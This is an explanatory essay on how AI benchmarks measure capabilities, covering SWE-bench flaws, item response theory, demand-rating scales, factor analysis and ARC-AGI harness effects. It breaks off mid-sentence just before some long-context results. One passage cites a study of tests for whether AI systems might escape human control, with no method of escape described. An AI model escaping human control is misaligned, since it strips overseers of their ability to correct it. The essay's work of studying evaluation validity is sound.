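Convenience sampling means using whatever items are easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones.

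A reader can check whether a test measures the skill it names by comparing its items with the work they are supposed to represent. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) makes this comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Nearly half of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and more than 80% come from five. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks and new features only 9%. The people who vetted the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour.

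This imbalance comes from how tasks were selected. The benchmark uses only changes that a project had already accepted and that came with new tests, and such changes tend to be small and self-contained. Reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions, although unclear requests are a normal part of an engineer's job. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a system.

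Benchmark creators can cover the full range of tasks they care about by first defining that range and then drawing items at random from each part of it. Giving rare items more weight afterwards is a poor substitute. For example, only three tasks in SWE-bench Verified were estimated to take more than four hours, which is too few to measure performance on long projects reliably, however heavily they are weighted.

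### Output requirements that are hard in themselves

A model that has the skill may still lose marks for giving its answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. Running the same model in a second harness can also reveal the problem. When Brand and Denain tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, it scored 33%, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different software. Some models in their tests often failed tasks because they could not operate the tools provided. The two harnesses also differed in other ways, so format does not explain the whole gap.

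Sometimes a test-taker cannot know what form the answer must take. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the automated tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. Even if every unaudited task is sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. Their research group, Epoch AI, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

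OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that accept incomplete solutions. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from the instructions.

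In safety testing, errors that lower a score can cause the false reassurance that Burden worries about. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes cybersecurity tests on which a Meta model's score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers used a better set-up. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's low scores were no evidence that it was safe.

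### Knowledge mixed with reasoning

Many reasoning problems also require facts. A wrong answer may result from bad reasoning or missing knowledge, and a correct answer may come from memory instead of reasoning. OpenAI found an example of a correct answer that drew on memory in SWE-bench Verified. One Django task could be passed only by adding an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced an option with this name around version 4.1. The model was credited with solving the problem, although part of the solution came from its memory of Django's history.

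Bean and colleagues recommend testing the necessary knowledge first and adjusting the reasoning score to allow for what the model does not know. One way to do so is to count only the items whose facts the model knows:

reasoning score = correct answers on those items / number of those items

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 200 questions about whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. Each question requires knowing how both drugs work and reasoning about their combined effect. The hospital first asks the models about each drug separately, in several phrasings, and records which facts each model gets right.

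| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200 | 138 (69%) | 116 (58%) |
| Questions whose facts the model knows | 180 | 120 |
| Correct answers on those questions | 135 | 108 |
| Reasoning score | 75% | 90% |

Model A has the higher total because it has more drug knowledge, but Model B uses its knowledge better. An engineer would try to improve A's reasoning and give B a drug database.

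However, Model B might know only about common drugs, and questions about those might be easier to reason about. The examiners should therefore compare the models on the questions whose facts both know. Suppose there are 110 of these, and A answers 84 correctly (76%) and B answers 99 (90%). The gap is still 14 percentage points, but the sample is smaller. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 23 points. B is probably the better reasoner, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

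The adjustment has limits. A model may state a fact when asked directly but fail to recall it while solving a problem, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning. The adjusted score is also the wrong one for some decisions. If the hospital has to choose one of these models today, without a database, it should choose A, because a wrong answer is as dangerous to a patient when it comes from missing knowledge as when it comes from poor reasoning.

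### Whether prediction is enough

One objection to checking which skill a test measures is that a hospital does not need to know whether the test measures reasoning, knowledge or a mixture if the score reliably predicts which model will give it more correct answers. Salaudeen and colleagues take a version of this argument from the psychologists Lissitz and Samuelsen, who wrote in 2007 that validation should depend on what a test is for. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores on college algebra, they may be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say what "mathematical reasoning" is. Burden also puts predictive validity first in AI evaluation.

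Past correlations between test scores and performance can support narrow claims in stable conditions, but they don't show which changes to the tasks would matter. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how two models did on 89 programming tasks and then on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the new versions may have been harder, so the drops don't prove that the models had memorised anything. Even so, predictions based on the original scores would have been too optimistic for the modified tasks.

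Kearns offers evidence that a theory of what tests measure can improve prediction. He compared two methods of predicting scores on benchmarks unlike those used to fit the methods. One compressed earlier scores into the numbers that best summarised them. The other assumed that an AI model's size affects a few distinct capabilities, and that these capabilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. The second method predicted the unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. This is a single comparison on one public collection of results from older models.

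Prediction also requires an outcome to check against, and for some of the most serious risks there is none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework from Salaudeen and colleagues to judge tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity, which compares a test with an accepted standard, because no such standard exists. Both those who warn about these risks and those who dismiss the warnings have to argue from what the tests measure. The same is true of claims about general capability, which by definition includes tasks that no one has tested yet.

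## How skill levels are estimated from test results

Even a valid test gives a score only for the items in it. An average score depends on both the system's ability and the items' difficulty, so researchers have to separate the two to predict how the system will do on other items.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to put ability and difficulty on one scale. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker gets an item right is

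P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The Greek letter θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly P changes as ability moves away from difficulty. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3, and an item has a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 2:

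P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (3 − 4))) = 1 / (1 + 7.39) ≈ 0.12

The model has a 12% chance of success, and a model with an ability of 5 would have an 88% chance. If the item's discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, and the item would be much less useful for telling the two models apart.

On a multiple-choice item, a model can also succeed by guessing. A third parameter, c, is the lowest chance of success that even a very weak test-taker has:

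P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally plausible options, the guessing parameter c is 0.25, and the model's chance of answering correctly rises from 12% to 34%. If some options are obviously wrong, c is higher.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so researchers estimate both from a table of results with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. They look for the values that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. An item that only the strongest test-takers get right will have a high estimated difficulty.

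The ability and difficulty estimates are relative, because adding ten to all of them would leave every probability of a correct answer unchanged. They also depend on who took the test. This is a bigger problem for AI systems than for people, because companies keep releasing new models while human populations change slowly. New test items are even harder to deal with, because an item has no difficulty estimate until several test-takers have tried it.

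### Rating what each item demands

A different approach is to judge an item's difficulty from its content. Lexin Zhou and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how long an item takes and how unusual it is, which make it harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. The rubric for unusualness accounts for contamination, because a model is more likely to have seen a common item in training.

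Each rubric describes demand levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example items per level. In one test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues base the levels on how rare success is among people. At level 3, a group of 10³, or 1,000, people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right. At level 4, the group would have to be ten times as large.

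OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings. The annotated collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Fifteen language models then attempted every item, and their results were used to draw a success curve for each model on each scale.

Most items make several demands at once. A chemistry question at level 2 for scientific knowledge may be at level 5 for mathematics, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry. For each point on a curve, the researchers therefore used only items on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left about 3,800 of the 16,108 items.

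A model's ability on a scale is the level at which its curve falls to 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural sciences, so it would get about half of the items at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. It answered 62% of the selected items correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower that average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability estimate, would stay the same. Another advantage over item response theory is that the estimate doesn't depend on other models' results.

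Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and quantities. They also did better on understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested this. In both families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. The battery has few items at level 5, and the best models still solved a good share of them, so these models' curves reach 50% somewhere beyond the hardest items. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20, and they gave this assumed point half the weight in the fit. An ability estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics to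 divide the top level further. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and measuring the much stronger models of late 2026 would require many more hard items.

### Predicting success on a new item

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is 1.25, so comparing averages would predict success. Comparing each ability with the matching demand predicts failure, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. This comparison also shows that a system with more of that ability, or an easier version of the item, would help.

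Turning two profiles into a probability requires deciding whether one ability can make up for another. Someone with poor eyesight can recognise a friend by voice, but general knowledge won't help someone who can't do algebra solve an equation. Applying the formula above to each gap between ability and demand, with a discrimination of 1, gives the four chances in the example as 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for the weakness, is 67%. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, and the lowest is 12%. Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average on all their scales, and one between the ordinary average and the geometric mean worked best.

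For their main predictions, they trained a separate random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, for each language model. It used an item's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to predict the probability that the language model would succeed.

They judged the predictions by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. They compared the forest with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was another random forest, which used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small Llama model they trained for the purpose.

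The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in percentage points in brackets. Stronger language models count for more in these averages.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word summaries | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

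On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model separated successes from failures as well as the demand-based predictor did, although its probabilities were less accurate. Demand levels were most useful on unfamiliar tasks, where predictors based on wording did much worse. But demand-based predictions were also weaker on unfamiliar tasks, which matters because a claim of general capability is about such tasks. The drop was largest for reasoning models. AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

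Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC for familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B), which is not the percentage of predictions that were right.

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rubrics to make testing cheaper by estimating models' full benchmark scores from a small sample of items with varied demands. With 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, its estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Choosing items by their demand ratings requires no earlier test results, so the method also works for a benchmark on which no model has been tested. A rival method based on item response theory requires the results of 319 other models to choose its sample.

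### What common benchmarks turned out to require

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures the skill in its name. Zhou and colleagues found two common problems. The first is a lack of specificity, which means that a benchmark's items also make heavy demands on other skills. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. The second is a lack of sensitivity, which means that the items cover too narrow a range of levels to tell weak systems from strong ones. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) had this problem.

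For the *Nature* version, the researchers rated further benchmarks that people have cited in arguments over whether language models can reason.

| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | Other important demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school word problems) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | Mostly levels 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Around level 3 | Expert knowledge |
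| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed puzzles) | Levels 3–4 | Long and unusual items |
| OlymMATH, hard version (olympiad problems) | Mostly level 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Levels 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, long solutions |

These differences explain some apparent contradictions. One 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, scored nearly 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard version. People could cite these scores as proof that AI can reason or that it can't, but they are what one would expect from a model that reasons well up to about level 3 or 4.

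A test designer can make a benchmark harder by combining many easy items into one. A model that gets simple additions right 98% of the time will get all ten additions in a combined item right only about 82% of the time, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

Zhou and colleagues use this effect to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. The paper reported that reasoning models collapse on large enough versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where players move a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, so a model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time and could not correct mistakes would finish without error only 36% of the time. The ratings fit this explanation, because the puzzles varied widely in length while their reasoning demands stayed at middle levels. The collapse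 is therefore weak evidence about how well the models reason, though it still matters for long projects.

Adding wrong options also lowers scores without changing the skill a question requires. In the earlier example, the model had a 34% chance of answering a question with four options correctly. With ten equally plausible options, c would be 0.10 and the model's chance would fall to 21%, even though its ability and the difficulty of the underlying question would be the same.

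These side effects account for much of what makes results predictable. When the researchers gave the random forest only an item's length, its unusualness and how hard the answer is to guess, it still reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. A predictor can therefore do fairly well on existing benchmarks without any information about reasoning or knowledge.

### Language models as annotators

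One objection to this method is that a language model, GPT-4o, rates the tests that other language models take. GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested, so if it rated items as easy whenever they were easy for it, its own results would look more predictable than they are.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, who rated a sample of items and reached a consensus over several rounds. They measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. The five people agreed with one another at 0.83 on average before the consensus, and GPT-4o agreed with the consensus at 0.86. Shuffling the answer options barely changed GPT-4o's ratings.

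Two other models also repeated the ratings. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus at 0.83 and gave predictions almost as good as those from GPT-4o's ratings. A much smaller Llama model's ratings agreed at 0.74 and gave somewhat worse predictions. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models when either of the other two did the rating, so its predictability cannot be only a result of having rated the test it took.

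This evidence mostly answers the objection that the method is circular, but the ratings contain errors. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters put it at 0. The human check covered only 900 of nearly 290,000 ratings, and different language models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. Ratings will also become harder to check as tests become harder. By the researchers' definition, perhaps one person in 100,000 can solve a level 5 item, so a small panel or GPT-4o may be unable to solve the items they are rating.

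The 18 scales may not measure 18 different abilities. Good predictions show that the ratings capture something about difficulty, but they don't show that each scale measures the ability it is named after. Six of the 19 measures predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19 did, with an AUROC of 0.742 compared with 0.747. Ratings for learning and abstraction also correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. An engineer who finds a low abstraction score should therefore test that ability directly before trying to improve it.

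### The general factor and model size

Factor analysis, which psychologists used to derive their categories of human ability, doesn't require anyone to rate the items. It needs only the scores on whole tests. With a single unobserved factor behind them, the model is

score = loading × factor + error

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If scores are on a standard scale, the square of the loading is the share of variation that the factor accounts for. In Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study, the average loading was 0.81, so one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation (0.81² is 0.66). According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests by categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit.

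A 2023 study of 29 models, led by Ryan Burnell, found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The number of factors may depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

Kearns argues that the general factor partly measures model size, which researchers usually express as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Here is a made-up example with two small models and two large ones.

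| Model | Size | Mathematics score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 30 | 40 |
| B | Small | 40 | 30 |
| C | Large | 70 | 80 |
| D | Large | 80 | 70 |

Within each size, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Across all four models, the two scores still have a correlation of 0.88, entirely because of the gap between small and large models. Factor analysis would suggest from this correlation that a single ability lies behind both scores.

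Real data suggest that model size is only part of the explanation. Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for about 25% of the variation in their general factor. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, which corresponds to about half of the factor's variation.

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which instead predict performance from capabilities estimated from benchmark scores. They took seven scores for each of 77 models and used principal component analysis to reduce them to three numbers per model. They then fitted S-shaped curves to predict how models would do on other, more complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on size or computing power alone.

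Kearns sees two problems with this method. The first of the three numbers accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores and again largely reflects model size. Principal component analysis also has no term for measurement error, so if errors in a benchmark's answer key favor some models, the method will count their extra marks as a capability.

The structured capabilities model that Kearns proposes combines the two traditions. In outline, it has two parts:

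capability = effect of size + other differences between models

score = loading × capability + measurement error

In the made-up example, the first line would account for the 40-point gap between small and large models, leaving mathematics and history as separate capabilities. On a large set of real results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the new statistical model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for the complexity of each method.

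Kearns's result undermines treating correlated benchmark scores as proof of a general ability in AI systems when the scores come from models of vastly different sizes. It doesn't rule out such an ability. If making a model larger improves it at almost everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for it. The method is harder to apply to commercial models because companies often keep their size secret. Zhou and colleagues could not give parameter counts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-mini or o1.

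### One number or a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts each model's overall ability on a single scale. Its method resembles item response theory, but it treats whole benchmarks as items and estimates a difficulty for each. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

If the best score on such a scale has been rising by 12 points a year, a new model that beats the record by 6 points has a lead equal to about half a year of progress.

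A single number suits this kind of comparison because it can track progress over several years, even as models reach the top of old benchmarks and researchers switch to new ones. However, a score has no meaning outside its scale, and like any total, it can hide very different strengths and weaknesses.

Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single rating of each item's overall difficulty and predicted results from that rating alone. AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 when they used the full set of demands. On new benchmarks the gap was smaller, at about 0.70 compared with 0.75. A profile is therefore clearly better than a single rating for predicting results on the kinds of task already in the battery, but only modestly better on unfamiliar ones. It can also identify the skill most likely to cause a failure, which a single rating cannot do.

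## How reasoning, retrieval and planning are tested

Estimating an ability requires test items that demand one skill and little else. Such items are hard to write for reasoning, retrieval and planning, the three skills in the hospital's literature review, because a system can often use one in place of another. For example, it may retrieve a well-known plan instead of making one. Most disputes about these tests are over which skill a model used or which one caused it to fail.

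### Reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles

Reasoning is the ability to reach conclusions that the available information supports but does not state. Testing it separately from memory requires problems that are new to the test-taker and need very little knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

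In a made-up item, the first grid has three blue shapes of two, three and five cells. The five-cell shape, at the bottom, turns red. The rule might be "colour the largest shape" or "colour the lowest shape". In the second example, the largest shape is at the top and again turns red, which rules out "colour the lowest shape". The new grid has shapes of three, seven and four cells, so the seven-cell shape should turn red. Solving the item requires only counting and an idea of what an object is.

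The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of the ARC-AGI tests. In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20% of the first test's private tasks by trying huge numbers of small programs. Making language models larger helped little. Scores rose only when companies trained models to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but combined several rules in one task. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds on the first test.

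*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that no model scored above 3.0% in May 2025, and treats scores below 5% as noise. By December, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The test tasks are private, so models cannot have memorised the answers, but they may still have learned the format. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. Doing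 this millions of times could cover so many kinds of puzzle that few in the private set would be truly new. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

Small and specialised systems now do well on ARC-AGI-2 too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though the small model is not generally capable. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 87.22 without internet access, on four modest graphics processors. A high score is good evidence that a system can solve puzzles of this type, but how much it shows beyond that depends on how the system was prepared.

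Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to reword a known problem or change its numbers. If a model has seen "Maria buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs", an examiner can ask about Omar, who buys 7 boxes of 8 pens. A model that multiplies will answer 56, while one that recalls the old answer will say 24. The examiner has to keep the difficulty constant, because larger numbers or clumsier wording could lower the score of a model that reasons well. The altered programming tasks that lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Kimi models were a test of this kind.

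### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win, so the test covers more than reasoning. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

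The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI)²

up to a cap slightly above the human standard, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose an agent matches the human standard on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

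(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%

although it finished four levels out of five. Thinking costs nothing under this rule, since only moves in the game count.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all of it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. A score of 70% on the private games could therefore be well above what most people would score.

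When the test came out, no frontier model scored above 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. The models had no tools and almost no instructions beyond being told to win. The foundation then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that these models also scored below 1%, and that the foundation traced their scores to three recurring kinds of error.

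### What the harness changed

OpenAI found another cause when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

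According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard harness, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. From September it published two scores, one with the standard harness and one with a "provider adapter". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories.

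| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the page's figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

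Both harnesses ran the same GPT-6.2 Astra model, so its 30-point gap cannot come from a difference in weights. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. It seems that Astra can work out the rules of nearly every game and act on them, but does not reliably write down everything it will need later. Playing under the standard harness is a bit like forgetting every thought between moves, with only a notebook to help. People who took the test could remember their own thoughts, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect.

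The results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support this reading. With the adapter, the score hardly depended on how much the model reasoned before each move, with 96.7% on the lowest setting and 98.6% on the highest. Under the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The standard run also cost more at the highest setting, about $26,000 compared with $17,000. The model needs much more reasoning when it has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from notes, and it still scores lower.

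Which score is more informative depends on the claim. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard harness, and keeping good notes is a useful ability in its own right. The adapter score is a better guide to what a product can do, since OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. The choice also affects the ranking, with Fable 5.2 leading on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leading with the adapter.

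Both a better model and a different harness contributed to the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, so comparing those two scores does not isolate the effect of either. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment but reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore wrong to credit the harness with the whole result.

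When people write a harness for this particular test, the foundation thinks the score partly measures their own intelligence. Before the launch, it tested Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had developed using three public games. The score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The scores were very high, but they cover only public games, and the researchers used the stronger model to rerun the games with weaker scores and kept the higher score for each.

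GPT-6 Astra developed something similar without such a harness. Under the standard harness, it tracked the game state and upcoming moves in notes written in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and acknowledges that they did not.

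In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but thinks the main open question is how robust the ability is outside such tests. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because the games in its test have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of the world. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, expected in early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Three kinds of retrieval

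Retrieval means finding information that already exists, but the term covers three different abilities. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system for the highest safe dose of a drug in people with kidney disease. The system might recall the dose from its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it learned in training. It might find the dose in a 900-page file that the pharmacist has pasted in. Or it might search a database for the current guideline. The typical failure is inventing a dose in the first case, overlooking a page in the second, and choosing a bad search term in the third.

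Examiners test recall from a model's weights by switching off search tools and asking short factual questions. This is the only kind of recall that Hendrycks and colleagues score. Examiners should count wrong answers separately from refusals. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers 60, gets 55 right and responds "I don't know" to the other 40. A gets more right, but it also gives 40 wrong answers, compared with B's five. A pharmacist would probably prefer B, particularly if it can look up the answers it lacks.

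### Finding a passage in a long input

Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long books. The simplest test of whether a model can use so much text is to plant one odd sentence in it. An examiner might add "The pharmacist keeps her bicycle in room 14" to a thousand pages of trial reports and ask where the bicycle is. Nothing else in the input is about bicycles, so a model can find the sentence by matching words, without understanding the reports.

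The task becomes much harder when the input contains distractors, which are passages that closely resemble the right one. Suppose eight sentences scattered through the reports each describe the bicycle moving to a different room, and the question is where it went on the eighth move. Matching words now turns up eight candidates, so a model that finds them all but cannot track their order will be right one time in eight. To count the moves reliably, the model also has to find every sentence. A model that finds each sentence 95% of the time, and so answers the single-sentence question correctly at that rate, will find all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸) if its misses are independent.

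In MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, the model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different response each time. The model then has to reproduce a particular response, such as the third. In the eight-needle version, the user makes the request eight times. Anthropic has included this test in the system cards it publishes with its models.

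In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on it than the model it replaced. All Things How gives these figures from the system card:

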